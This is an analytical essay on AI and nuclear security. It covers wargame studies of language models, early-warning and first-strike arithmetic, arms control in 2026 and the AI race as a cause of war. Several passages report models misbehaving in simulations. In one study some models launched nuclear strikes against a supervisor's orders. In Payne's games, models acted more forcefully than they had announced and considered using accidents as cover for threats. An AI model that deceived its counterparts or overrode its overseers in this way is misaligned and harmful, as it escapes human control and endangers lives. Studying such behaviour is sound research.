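Ordinary diplomacy scores 0, a violent act 28 and a nuclear strike 60. If Green had bombed the ships instead of imposing sanctions, its total would be 30. The researchers track the average total of all eight nations on each day of the game and never show the models the scores.

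The weights are a matter of judgement and can mislead. Five rounds of sanctions score the same as one nuclear strike. In the games with a neutral start, GPT-4 averaged 9.8 without committing a single violent act, while Llama-2-Chat averaged 4.4 although it occasionally used nuclear weapons. Most people would still prefer GPT-4's advice here, so the counts of each kind of action are more informative than the score.

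### What the newest models choose

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026) is a much larger test that uses single questions instead of whole games. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, about half of them crises. The team turned these into 9,514 prompts by putting different real states in the decision-maker's role and adding sentences to the text. Eight American and Chinese models answered each prompt five times, giving about 380,000 answers. In the crises, a model had to recommend no escalation, a threat or use of conventional force, or a threat or use of nuclear force.

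Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2% of its crisis answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were far more common, at 8% to 22% depending on the model. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the crisis prompts, and on 24% of the prompts a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the most consistent crisis answers but also recommended nuclear use most often.

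Caution in a crisis didn't carry over to other questions either. Gemini chose "no escalation" more often than any other model, but it declined to cooperate on arms control in 69% of its answers. (Jensen and colleagues work at CSIS and at Scale AI, a company that builds decision systems for the American military, so some of them have a commercial interest in the subject. They say plainly that they don't support using these models to make nuclear decisions.)

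The other major study of 2026, *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne 2026), had much more alarming results. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose one of 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action could differ from the announcement. By Payne's count, models used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for military targets, in 95% of the games. Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but only because the game randomly made some nuclear moves more extreme to imitate accidents. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent backed down only a quarter of the time.

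Part of the gap between the two studies comes from the number of choices in each game. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, so the two players made about 31 choices per game. If each choice had a 2% chance of being a nuclear strike, nearly half of the games would include one (1 − 0.98^31 ≈ 47%). Payne's count may also be a little high, because he seems to count everything from a limited nuclear strike upwards as use, and his menu ranks threats to destroy cities above limited strikes.

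The rules of Payne's game probably explain much of the rest. The side that acts more forcefully gains territory in proportion to the difference in force, and the game ends when one side is far enough ahead. It cannot end in a negotiated settlement. No model ever chose any of the eight conciliatory options, even when losing. Payne finds this "somewhat alarming", but a concession loses territory under these rules, so the models may simply have been playing well. Testing whether they are reluctant to compromise in general would require running the same crises with a rule that rewards both sides for avoiding war.

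### Older models and human players

The first studies used models that are now several generations old. All five of Rivera and colleagues' models escalated at the start, and none de-escalated statistically significantly later. GPT-3.5 escalated the most of the ordinary models, and its average escalation score rose from 10 to 26 over a game with a neutral start. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons. Newer models were not necessarily better. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a 2025 study of 12 later models by Xu and colleagues. In that study, some models launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders, and more advanced reasoning did not remove the problem.

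These results are hard to judge without knowing what people would do in the same position. *Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Max Lamparth and colleagues, compared models with national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Jensen and colleagues summarise the result as showing that models can be more aggressive than experts, and that the models' answers change with the scenario. Payne calls the models significantly more aggressive. The weaker summary is safer to rely on, because if the models' answers depend on the scenario, the difference between models and experts may shrink or disappear in another crisis.

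People also escalate in wargames. Proud Prophet, a 1983 American exercise involving the country's top defence officials, ended in a simulated nuclear war, as the political scientist Paul Bracken described in *The Second Nuclear Age* (2012). In the RAND wargame with autonomous weapons, human players also let the conflict grow. A model that escalates is therefore not necessarily worse than the staff it advises.

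Two projects from 2026 offer better points of comparison for models' decisions. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* gives six recent models the same briefings and options as groups of students. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* compares models' choices in a dispute over Greenland with the record of territorial disputes between 1945 and 2015. Neither comparison is perfect, because the students have never run a country and past leaders didn't choose from a list of eight actions.

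### Why the models escalate

The wording of the prompt is the cause best supported by experiments that change one thing and keep everything else the same. Jensen and colleagues added two sentences to the prompts for some crises, one saying that the state's survival was in danger and one raising the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike. Together, these sentences raised the share of nuclear threats and strikes by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek-V3.2 and by about 4 for GPT-5.2 and GLM-4.7, but made no significant difference to the other five models.

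The name of the state had a larger effect. On average, the models recommended a nuclear option in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and in about 10% when advising the United States. This difference may not be a bias, since some states do threaten early nuclear use. The pattern also varies between tests. Elbaum and Panter note that in an earlier test of general foreign policy by many of the same researchers, models were most aggressive when they played the United States or Britain.

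Elbaum and Panter showed that users can also make a model less prone to escalate. They repeated part of Rivera and colleagues' game with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. Adding fewer than 50 words to the prompt, asking the model to write down de-escalation strategies before acting, cut the average escalation score by 57%. Lowering the "temperature", a setting that controls how random the output is, cut it by up to 48%. They conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature.

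That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The experiment used one model and didn't measure whether the nations achieved their aims, so a nation that gave in to every demand could have scored very well. And if a short instruction can make a model this much calmer, another can probably make it more aggressive, and a staff that wants aggressive advice is likely to write one that does.

*The Prompt War* (Chupilkin, 2025) tests how features of a situation affect a language model's support for military intervention. Chupilkin wrote five scenarios in which a leader considers intervening and varied seven features, such as whether the chance of victory was high or low, to produce 128 versions of each scenario. GPT-4o-mini rated every version 100 times on a scale from 0 ("definitely not") to 100 ("definitely invade"). The average rating was 35. High domestic support raised the rating by 26 points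 and a high chance of victory raised it by 23, while heavy civilian casualties lowered it by only 6.

The small effect of civilian deaths is less alarming than it looks, because Chupilkin's high figure for them (at least 10,000) was only twice his low one, while his high figure for military deaths was ten times the low one. The results also varied more across models than his phrase "remarkably consistent" suggests. In the one scenario he repeated on four other models, GPT-4o gave an average rating of 2 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 gave 39, and Sonnet gave lower ratings when the chance of victory was better.

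Deadlines may make models more willing to escalate, but the evidence is mixed. In Payne's open-ended games, GPT-5.2 was so restrained that it lost every time to the other models. With a deadline it won six games out of eight, and the most extreme step it typically took rose from placing nuclear weapons near the front to threatening the enemy's cities. But the scenarios with deadlines were also more frightening. In one, the models were told that whoever struck first would probably survive, and in another that "all options must be considered". Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the rest of the scenario. Chupilkin isolated the effect of a similar pressure, a closing window of opportunity. It added only 1 point to GPT-4o-mini's ratings but 19 to Sonnet's, so time pressure may matter a great deal for some models and hardly at all for others.

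The list of actions offered to the models also has some influence on their choices. When Jensen and colleagues repeated a sample of their questions with the extra option "None of the above", the models chose it in 12 of 64 crisis answers. But most of the alternatives the models then proposed were close to something already on the list, so a poor list doesn't explain most of the escalation.

The two most common explanations have the least experimental support. One is that models learn from books and articles that cover how wars start much more than how crises end peacefully. Rivera and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis that still needs testing. A proper test would train two otherwise identical models on different texts, which is expensive. The nearest comparison is between GPT-4 and a raw version that had not gone through the final stage of training, in which people rate the model's answers.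 The raw version chose nuclear strikes for about 7% of its actions, and the finished version chose none. This suggests that the final training can restrain a model, but the raw version was also worse at following instructions, and GPT-3.5 escalated a lot despite similar training.

Models may also escalate because they have nothing at stake, since they can't die in a nuclear war or grieve for anyone who does. Rivera and colleagues told their models that the actions would have real consequences, and the models still escalated. But every model got this instruction, so there is no way to tell whether it affected their behavior. Human players aren't in any danger during a wargame either.

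### From the game to a real crisis

None of these studies proposes putting a language model in command of nuclear forces, and seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use them. The discussion of deterrence covers how firm those promises are. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) recommends using games between models as a source of hypotheses, not as a replacement for historical research or experiments with people. The rate of nuclear strikes in a game therefore can't be read as a forecast.

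The more realistic danger is that a tired staff asks a model once and passes on the answer. Suppose a model recommends a nuclear threat in one run out of five. If five officers each ask the same question, the chance that at least one receives that recommendation is 1 − 0.8^5, or 67%. An officer who already favours a threat can also keep asking until the model recommends one. The leader then sees a well-written recommendation but not the less aggressive answers. Automation bias would make this worse under time pressure.

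Advice can also do harm even if no one follows it. Planners usually give a leader a few courses of action to compare. If a model regularly includes a nuclear threat, the leader may start to see the threat as a normal option and a conventional attack listed beside it as moderate. Jensen and colleagues similarly worry that such tools could help make nuclear threats seem ordinary.

A model's predictions of a rival's behaviour may be riskier still, because they are often good, and staff who have seen a model predict several moves correctly have less reason to question the next prediction. In Payne's games, Claude's forecasts were usually fairly close to what its opponent did. In one crisis with a 12-turn limit, Claude was well ahead on turn 11 and took GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign of weakening resolve. It predicted that GPT-5.2 would stage a nuclear demonstration, such as a test explosion,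 but GPT-5.2 threatened Claude's cities instead and won. People also misread restraint in this way.

Rivera, Payne, Chupilkin, and Elbaum and Panter all studied models that made decisions themselves rather than advising a person, and Jensen and colleagues list the effect on human decisions as a subject for future research. Horowitz and Kahn did test how people respond to a machine's advice, but only on recognising aircraft. An experienced minister might ignore a chatbot's view of a blockade, or might rely on it heavily at three in the morning, and these experiments can't show which is more likely.

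### Could a model help to calm a crisis?

Some of the same abilities could help diplomats. A foreign ministry could use a model to compare a week of statements from a rival government and pick out changes in tone, or to list ways a planned naval exercise might look like preparation for an attack. In one of Payne's games, Claude wrote that both sides might be mistaking defensive preparations for a coming first strike, and it de-escalated. In another, it described the escalation as extremely dangerous but then escalated massively. Diplomatic staff could therefore find a model's diagnosis helpful while ignoring its recommendation.

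Models may also be good at drafting offers. When Jensen and colleagues let models reject the listed answers to arms-control questions, the models did so in 14 of 24 cases and proposed conditional cooperation in all 14. This is promising, since many agreements begin with one side offering to stop if the other does. Cicero, a program that researchers at Meta presented in 2022, reached human level at Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances. But it combined a language model with a separate planning program, and a board game has fixed rules about what each side can win.

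An adviser that is good at bargaining may also be good at deceiving, which is a serious drawback in a crisis. In the middle range of Payne's menu, from a nuclear test explosion to a limited nuclear strike, 70% of Claude's actions were more forceful than it had announced. When an accident happened, only the side that had it knew it was an accident, and that side could have said so publicly. In several games, models instead considered using the accident as cover for further threats or to make the opponent think they were reckless. A government that followed such advice would give up the main benefit of a hotline, which is being able to explain a mistake before the other side responds to it.

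Staffs that want to use language models anyway could put the same question to several models many times, from the rival's point of view as well as their own, and show the leader the full range of answers. This would take a few minutes and would at least reveal when a confident recommendation was partly due to chance. Researchers could test whether such an assistant calms people by running the same crisis with two groups of experienced officials and giving the assistant to only one group.

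## AI and the stability of nuclear deterrence

Nuclear deterrence is safest when no leader has to choose between launching the country's nuclear missiles and risking their destruction in an enemy attack. Each side therefore needs a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. Military AI could weaken this capability by helping an attacker find missiles, shoot them down or cut them off from their commanders. It could also change early warning, where a mistake might convince a government that an attack has begun.

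### Why the second strike matters

Before nuclear weapons, a state usually had to beat an enemy's army before it could destroy the enemy's cities. Missiles removed that step, as James Fearon explains in his chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, yet invading it would be extremely dangerous as long as some of its nuclear weapons would survive a first strike. Fearon compares older great-power wars to wrestling matches, which depend on strength and skill, and crises between nuclear powers to auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome.

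Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, describes a stable situation as one in which neither side feels pressure to strike first, even during a crisis, so war can happen only if someone wants it. He expects a state's use of AI to depend on its confidence in its second strike. A government that doubts it could retaliate may accept unreliable automation for its speed rather than wait for human judgement, which a more confident government has time to do. This is plausible, but Horowitz admits there is hardly any evidence yet to test it.

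### The arithmetic of a first strike

Suppose a state has 100 mobile launchers with one missile each, and an attacker destroys each launcher with probability q. On average, 100(1 − q) launchers survive. If the losses are independent of one another, the chance that none survives is q^100.

At q = 0.9, about ten launchers survive, and the chance that none does is about 0.003%. At q = 0.99, about one survives, and the chance that none does is 37%. Raising q by nine percentage points therefore turns a hopeless attack into a gamble, though still a terrible one, since the attacker has a 63% chance of facing at least one nuclear missile in reply. According to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), President Trump told Fox News in November that "you only need about ten" nuclear weapons, which is about the number of launchers that would survive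 at q = 0.9.

The results depend heavily on the assumptions, as the table shows.

| Assumptions | Average number of surviving launchers | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 100 launchers, q = 0.9 | 10 | 0.003% |
| 100 launchers, q = 0.99 | 1 | 37% |
| 100 launchers, q = 0.999 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 10 launchers, q = 0.9 | 1 | 35% |
| 100 launchers and 100 perfect decoys, q = 0.99, weapons for only 100 targets | about 50 | practically zero |
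| 100 launchers that share one weakness, which the attacker exploits with probability 0.9 | 10 | 90% |

Decoys help the defender by drawing weapons away from real launchers. If the attacker can't tell 100 real launchers from 100 fakes and can strike only 100 of the 200, about half of the real ones will escape attack. The attacker can respond by buying more weapons or better image-recognition software, but a fake launcher usually costs much less than a nuclear missile.

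Correlated failures can remove this safety. In the last row, all the launchers depend on the same camouflage or the same radio link, and the attacker has a 90% chance of defeating it. Ten launchers still survive on average, as in the first row, but now either all 100 survive or none does. The chance of retaliation therefore falls from almost certain to 10%, which a planner who looks only at average survivors would miss.

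Correlation can also hurt the attacker. If there is a 10% chance that the attacker's tracking network fails everywhere at once, the chance of destroying all the launchers cannot exceed 90%, however accurate each strike becomes.

### Finding launchers and submarines

Long-endurance drones, together with satellites and software that combines their data, might track mobile launchers almost in real time. But an intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, and a launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour would by then be 20 kilometres away, far outside the few kilometres within which a typical warhead could destroy it. The attacker would have to correct the missiles' aim in flight or use weapons based much closer, for every launcher at once. Meanwhile, the defender would be hiding launchers in tunnels and jamming the drones. Horowitz thinks so many things could go wrong that an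 attacker would probably hesitate.

Submarines are even harder to find. Navies could place sensors in narrow passages, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, and use software to pick out the faint sound of a passing submarine. The US Navy's Task Force Ocean tried to train software to track submarines better than people can. But radio hardly travels through seawater, so an underwater drone that detects a submarine has trouble reporting it, and the drone's small battery limits how long it can follow the submarine. Horowitz concludes that tracking even British and Chinese submarines, which have to use known passages, would require so many sensors that progress in AI alone wouldn't be enough.

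### Missile defence and cyberattack

Missile defence threatens deterrence most when combined with a first strike. Suppose the strike destroys 90% of the launchers and a defensive shield then stops 90% of the missiles fired by the remaining launchers. Each original missile then has a 1% chance of getting through, so the attacker has the same 37% chance of escaping retaliation as in the second row of the table. Neither the strike nor the shield looks decisive alone. A government may therefore find a rival's shield threatening even if the shield could never stop a full-scale attack.

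Fearon lists many ways to get past better missile defences. A state can use manoeuvring missiles that change course unpredictably, or surround its warheads with decoys. It can also avoid missiles entirely, as Russia is trying to do with Poseidon, a nuclear-armed torpedo designed to travel long distances without a crew. At the extreme, a state could smuggle small bombs into an enemy's cities in advance. These options support his view that a perfect defence is very unlikely, but some would make the world more dangerous. Someone could steal a hidden bomb or set it off by accident, and its discovery might start a war.

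A cyberattack on command systems could cause the kind of shared failure in the last row of the table, because one flaw might block the launch order to every missile. Fearon proposes keeping these systems physically separate from outside networks and giving commanders printed code tables that no hacker can reach. He adds that a cyberattack would probably work only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons before the defender repaired the damage.

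Keeping computers off the internet doesn't fully protect them. The Stuxnet program damaged Iranian centrifuges around 2010 even though the plant's control computers had no internet connection. The secrecy of intrusions is a further problem for Fearon's argument, since a state can build decoys once it sees that a rival has better satellites, but it can't respond to an intrusion it hasn't discovered.

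### Johnson, Fearon and the fear of a disarming strike

In *AI and the Bomb* (2023), the political scientist James Johnson makes one of the most thorough cases that AI destabilises deterrence. In Rendall and colleagues' summary, AI could help an attacker find submarines and mobile launchers and break into command systems, and help third parties spread false information during a crisis. States might then hand more decisions to machines, especially weaker states that fear falling behind. Johnson also warns that software trained on human data will carry over the biases of the states and engineers that produce it. Governments that fear a disarming strike may be quick to launch their weapons, even if such a strike is impossible.

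Fearon argues that the strike could not work against a state that takes reasonable precautions. He uses "AGI" broadly, for everything from current AI to systems far beyond human ability, and argues that even the most capable would have limits. If a commander chooses a submarine's route by tossing a coin in private, no AI system can predict the route beforehand. The attack would also consist of thousands of uncertain steps that nobody could rehearse under real conditions. An AI system could estimate q at 0.999, but the attacker could not reliably check the estimate. Fearon cites the RAND researcher Edward Geist for the stronger claim that combining all the sensor data well enough may be impossible for any computer. That claim is less certain than the one about rehearsal, because it depends on how the task is defined, and an attacker might accept an approximate answer.

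The two arguments conflict less than they seem to. Fearon grants that better first-strike tools could set off an arms race and increase mutual fear in a crisis, and Johnson accepts that AI might make some nuclear weapons easier to protect. Fearon is more convincing about deliberate attacks on large, varied arsenals like those of the United States and Russia. Johnson is more convincing about a state with ten launchers, which at q = 0.9 would have a 35% chance of losing them all in a first strike. Johnson's worry is also stronger for any government that can't tell how well a rival can track its launchers.

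Uncertainty about q affects the two sides differently. An attacker has to consider that q might be as low as 0.9, while a defender has to consider that it might be as high as 0.99. Uncertainty can therefore discourage a planned attack and still make the defender nervous enough to fire early.

A short article from the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation, describes a dilemma for people who want to win an AI race. The winner won't rule the world if advanced AI leaves nuclear deterrence intact, but if it undermines deterrence, everyone is in serious danger, including the winner.

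### When an alarm means an attack

A country that fears losing its missiles in an attack may plan to launch them before the enemy's warheads land. This policy, called launch on warning, depends on reliable warnings. As in targeting, even an accurate system can give mostly false alarms when what it looks for is rare. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability after new evidence, shows how much the chance that an alarm is real depends on how likely an attack was beforehand.

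Suppose a system detects a real attack 99% of the time and gives a false alarm with a probability of 1 in 10,000 a day, or about once every 27 years. If p is the chance of an attack on a given day, then:

Probability that an alarm means an attack = 0.99p / [0.99p + 0.0001(1 − p)]

In a quiet period, p might be one in a million. A million such days would contain about one real attack and 100 false alarms, so only about 1% of alarms would be real. In a severe crisis, p might be one in 1,000. A million such days would contain 1,000 attacks, of which the system would detect 990, and again about 100 false alarms, so about 91% of alarms would be real.

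The difference comes entirely from what people believed before the alarm, since the sensors are no better in the crisis. People have no record of past nuclear attacks to test that belief against. The next table shows how easily the 91% figure changes.

| Situation when the alarm sounds | Chance that it means an attack |
|---|---|
| Quiet period, p = 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% |
| Crisis, p = 1 in 1,000 | 91% |
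| Leaders think p is 1 in 1,000, but it is really 1 in 100,000 | 9% |
| Crisis in which exercises and unusual launches make false alarms ten times as common | 50% |
| Crisis in which an independent, equally good radar sees nothing | 9% |

The third row is the most worrying because a frightened government would act on a figure of 91% when the correct one was 9%. A second sensor is valuable, as the last row shows, but only if it uses different physics from the first and can detect the missiles from where it is. Ground radar can't detect them until they rise above the horizon, so waiting for it uses up several of the minutes leaders have.

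### Petrov's decision in 1983

On 26 September 1983 the Soviet satellite warning system, Oko, reported an American missile launch, and then four more. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, correctly told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. It had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as missile launches.

Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier, killing 269 people, and Soviet leaders feared a surprise attack. Petrov later said the computer had given the alarm its highest reliability rating. But he expected a real American attack to involve far more than five missiles, he knew the system was new, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. Horowitz writes that nuclear war could easily have followed if Petrov had trusted the machine. This may overstate the danger, since Petrov's superiors would still have had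 to decide how to respond, but a wrong report would have left them with less time and worse information.

An automated adviser that only repeated the satellite's rating would have reported an attack. One that used Bayes' rule might have done no better, because its answer would have depended on a number an engineer had entered beforehand. It would have put the chance of an attack at 91% with the crisis figures above and at 1% with the figures for a quiet period.

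A better adviser would also have used the number of missiles. Suppose only 1% of real attacks would begin with as few as five missiles, while half of all false alarms would show that few. The chance of an attack then falls from 91% to about 17%. This is close to Petrov's own reasoning, but it works only if the designers have considered a five-missile alarm and chosen sensible probabilities for it.

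Machine learning doesn't remove that difficulty, because there is no dataset of real nuclear attacks to train a program on. Engineers would have to simulate them, as Horowitz points out, so the program would learn what its designers imagined an attack would look like. If nobody had thought to simulate sunlight on clouds at that angle, the program might have given a wrong answer with high confidence. It might also have treated five missiles as too few to be an attack. Nobody can know which it would have done, and that uncertainty is itself a good reason not to rely on such a program alone.

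### Perimeter and the delegation of launch

During the Cold War, the Soviet Union went further towards automation with Perimeter, often called the "dead hand". Accounts differ on how it worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. In the account Horowitz considers most common, the system would look for signs of a nuclear attack and then try to contact the General Staff. If nobody answered, it would pass launch authority to local commanders and fire rockets that broadcast the order to strike. People would still have been involved in the final step, but would have had little reason to doubt the order.

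A serious argument for the Soviet Perimeter system was that a leader who knows retaliation will follow even if Moscow is destroyed has less reason to launch on a doubtful warning. But Perimeter could only deter an enemy who knew about it, and the Soviet government kept it secret. It also replaced the risk that a leader would launch too hastily with the risk that a mistaken signal would trigger a launch.

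A fully automatic launch would be reckless. With a false-alarm probability of 1 in 10,000 a day, a system that fired at every alarm would have a 31% chance of starting a nuclear war by mistake within ten years and a 67% chance within thirty. If a person correctly rejected nine out of ten false alarms, the thirty-year risk would fall to about 10%. That is still unacceptable, so the system needs better data or a slower response as well as a person.

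Several nuclear-armed states, including the United States, China, Britain and France, have said that humans will control decisions to use nuclear weapons. If kept, these promises would rule out a fully automatic launch, but they don't guarantee that the people deciding will have good information. A president normally sees a summary of satellite and radar data and has no time to examine the signals. If software has wrongly labelled a reflection as five missiles, the president can approve or refuse a launch but probably can't discover the error.

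Automation bias can weaken the human check further. In experiments by the psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues, which Horowitz describes, people without an automated aid did better at a monitoring task than people with a very reliable but imperfect one. Those with the aid followed its wrong advice even when fully reliable indicators contradicted it. People deciding about nuclear weapons would surely be more careful than these participants, but they would also be more frightened and have less time.

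Garcia regards the use of AI in nuclear command, control and communications as the most serious long-term risk of military AI. But the danger depends on what the AI does. A program that schedules radar repairs is much less dangerous than one that determines whether the radar has detected a missile. A program that recommends a response is even more dangerous, because it can base a plan on a false warning.

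Some states may also be more tempted to automate than others. Horowitz suggests that the temptation may be stronger for North Korea or Pakistan, which have reason to worry about losing their weapons, than for the United States. Autocratic leaders have another motive, because machines can't join a coup. Russian sources have discussed uncrewed nuclear bombers, while the general in charge of American bombers said in 2016 that he wanted a crew aboard the new B-21, particularly because it would carry nuclear weapons.

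### How AI could make deterrence steadier

AI could also give leaders more time. If software detects a launch, or recognises that an apparent launch is only a reflection, two minutes sooner, a president can use those minutes to ask for radar confirmation. The benefit depends on how the government uses the time. In conventional targeting, armed forces have tended to use the time saved by software to handle more targets, but a nuclear staff has only one decision to make and strong reasons to make it slowly.

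Reducing false alarms would help more. If better software cut the daily chance of a false alarm from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000, a system that now gives one about every 27 years would give one about every 270 years. The remaining alarms would be more believable, which would be useful in a real attack but dangerous in a false alarm. In a quiet period, the chance that an alarm meant an attack would rise from 1% to about 9%, so most alarms would still be false.

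According to Horowitz, people tend to trust a new technology too much at first. After accidents, they may trust it too little even though it has improved, and an officer might then ignore a program that has correctly identified a false alarm. He thinks training and experience eventually bring trust into line with performance. In the nuclear case, experience is hard to get, because operators may go a whole career without seeing a serious alarm.

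The defender can also use AI to protect its nuclear forces. Software could plan unpredictable routes for launchers, make decoys behave like real launchers, or search command networks for flaws before an enemy finds them. Uncrewed submarines or aircraft that stay out for months might help a small nuclear power protect its weapons, although an accident far from any human crew would be harder to stop. Fearon adds that widespread hacking might make every government less sure that its own complicated attack would work. These are good reasons to expect AI to help defenders as well as attackers, but the defenses may arrive later than the threats, and a state could fear for its weapons in the meantime.

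Horowitz also argues that armed forces want their weapons to work and dislike giving up control of them. As in targeting, these preferences should keep them from making the crudest mistakes, such as connecting a chatbot to a launch system, but not from gradually coming to depend more on software.

### Nuclear arms control in 2026

The United States and Russia have had no treaty limiting their long-range nuclear weapons since New START expired in February 2026. It allowed each country 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and it provided for inspections, which stopped in 2020. Russia offered to keep to the warhead limits for another year if the United States did the same. Daryl Kimball writes in an opinion piece for the Arms Control Association, *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), that Trump turned the offer down. Moscow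 says it never received an answer, according to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm trong kiểm soát*. Nothing replaced the treaty, and the Kremlin's spokesman called the situation "extremely dangerous" in October.

Trump, Xi and Putin discussed nuclear weapons together in Shenzhen on 19 November. They repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", a formula that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev first adopted in 1985, and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no limits and announced no steps towards any. None of the points that the Arms Control Association lists from the declaration concerns AI. The promise to talk is a small achievement, because the three countries have held a formal dialogue on nuclear matters since 2010 with Britain and France, the other two nuclear powers that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises,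 without tangible results.

A three-way agreement is harder to reach than the old two-way ones. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) describes a shift from a nuclear order led by the United States and Russia to a more volatile one with three leading powers. China has long said that the United States and Russia must make deep cuts first because their arsenals are much larger. Xi didn't repeat that condition in Shenzhen, which may be a sign of flexibility or simply an omission. Russia wants any future talks to take account of British and French weapons, and France has said that it will enlarge its arsenal and stop publishing its warhead count.

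AI makes limits on the number of nuclear weapons harder to accept. If a government thinks that a rival's better tracking has raised the chance of losing each launcher in an attack from 0.9 to 0.99, it needs 1,000 launchers instead of 100 to expect ten to survive. Decoys cost less than more launchers, but they also make it harder for a rival to count the real weapons and confirm that a limit is being kept. A government may therefore have to choose between protecting its missiles and letting others verify how many it has. Inspections can ease this conflict, but the United States and Russia no longer inspect each other's nuclear forces.

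The United States and Russia still have an agreement to announce certain missile launches in advance, as do China and Russia, according to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility*. China has no such agreement with the United States, but it notified Washington of missile tests into the Pacific in 2024 and 2026. The council considers a three-way notification agreement one of the more realistic next steps. It also suggests that China set up a risk-reduction centre like the 24-hour centres in Washington and Moscow.

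Advance notice of a launch needs no advanced software and improves early warning by removing a cause of false alarms, but it has to reach the radar operators. In January 1995, Russian radar operators took a Norwegian research rocket for a possible missile from an American submarine, and President Boris Yeltsin's aides brought him the case used to authorise a nuclear strike. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks before, but nobody had passed the message on to the operators.

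## The race to superintelligence as a reason for war or sabotage

Some analysts think the race to build superintelligence, in the research sense of the word, could lead a government to expect that it will be at a rival's mercy in a few years. A government that believed it was losing might then start a preventive war, which aims to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. (A pre-emptive strike responds to an attack thought imminent.) The government might also try to sabotage the rival's project and hope that the conflict went no further. Advance notice of missile launches can help prevent a nuclear war that nobody wants, but it can't prevent a war that a government chooses for this reason.

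### What the winner might gain

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let one actor dominate all others. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that superintelligence would provide one, and that those who had it would "wield complete dominance over those who don't."

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts this claim for the sake of argument and works out what it requires. Military capability would have to increase suddenly, because rivals could match a gradual improvement with projects of their own, or attack the leader before its lead became decisive. The new system would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence, since nobody can give orders to a state that can still destroy their cities. Fearon's doubts about a disarming strike therefore apply here too.

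The leap might come from AI that does scientific research. *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), describes a scenario in which, by 2030, AI makes progress in undersea sensing ten times faster. By 2040, navies would have made advances that would have taken a century at the old pace, and the last of twelve planned American missile submarines would not yet have gone on its first deployment.

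None of the national-security experts interviewed was confident of predicting the future. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, said that the military effect of AI depends mainly on how well armed forces absorb it, which counts against a sudden advantage. He compared an unprepared force to a guest at a feast whose jaw is wired shut. Even a brilliant design for a submarine detector needs factories, ships and trained crews.

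Spies may also shorten any lead, as Soviet agents did when they stole atomic bomb secrets from the American Manhattan Project. A monopoly doesn't automatically bring dominance either. Only the United States had atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, yet the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in 1948. Aschenbrenner's supporters could reply that the United States had few bombs then, and that superintelligence would improve every kind of weapon at once. Nobody can settle this before such a system exists, but a government can go to war over an advantage that would never have appeared.

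### Why fear of the future can cause a war today

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon asked why states fight when war destroys things they could have divided between them. One of his answers is the commitment problem. Two states may fail to reach a deal that both would prefer to war because one of them can't commit to keeping the deal once it becomes stronger.

Suppose a declining state and a rising rival dispute a prize worth 1, such as control over the rules of the international order. The declining state would win a war today with probability 0.5, and each side would lose 0.1 by fighting. War today is worth 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 to each of them. If the balance of power stayed the same, any division that gave each state at least 0.4 would be at least as good for both as fighting.

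Now suppose the rival is about to build superintelligence, which will cut the declining state's chance of winning to 0.1. The rival could expect 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 from a war, so it would concede at most 0.2. It can promise more today, but no higher authority could hold it to that promise. It can only concede more now, while it is still weak, and it cannot concede more than the whole prize.

Let w be the share of the total weight that the declining state gives to the future. The best peace it can hope for is worth:

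(1 − w) × 1 + w × 0.2 = 1 − 0.8w

This is less than 0.4, the value of war, when the future carries more than 75% of the weight (w > 0.75). No concession today can then prevent war. A state that expects to be dominated permanently will put nearly all the weight on the future, so superintelligence is an unusually bad case of the problem.

Neither side in this example is aggressive or misinformed. The declining state attacks to avoid the peace it would have to accept later, even if the rival never intended to attack it. The next table shows how the result changes with the other assumptions when today's chance of winning stays at 0.5.

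| Chance of winning later | Cost of war to each side | No deal is possible if the future's weight is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 75% |
| 0 | 0.1 | 67% |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | A deal is always possible |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | A deal is always possible |
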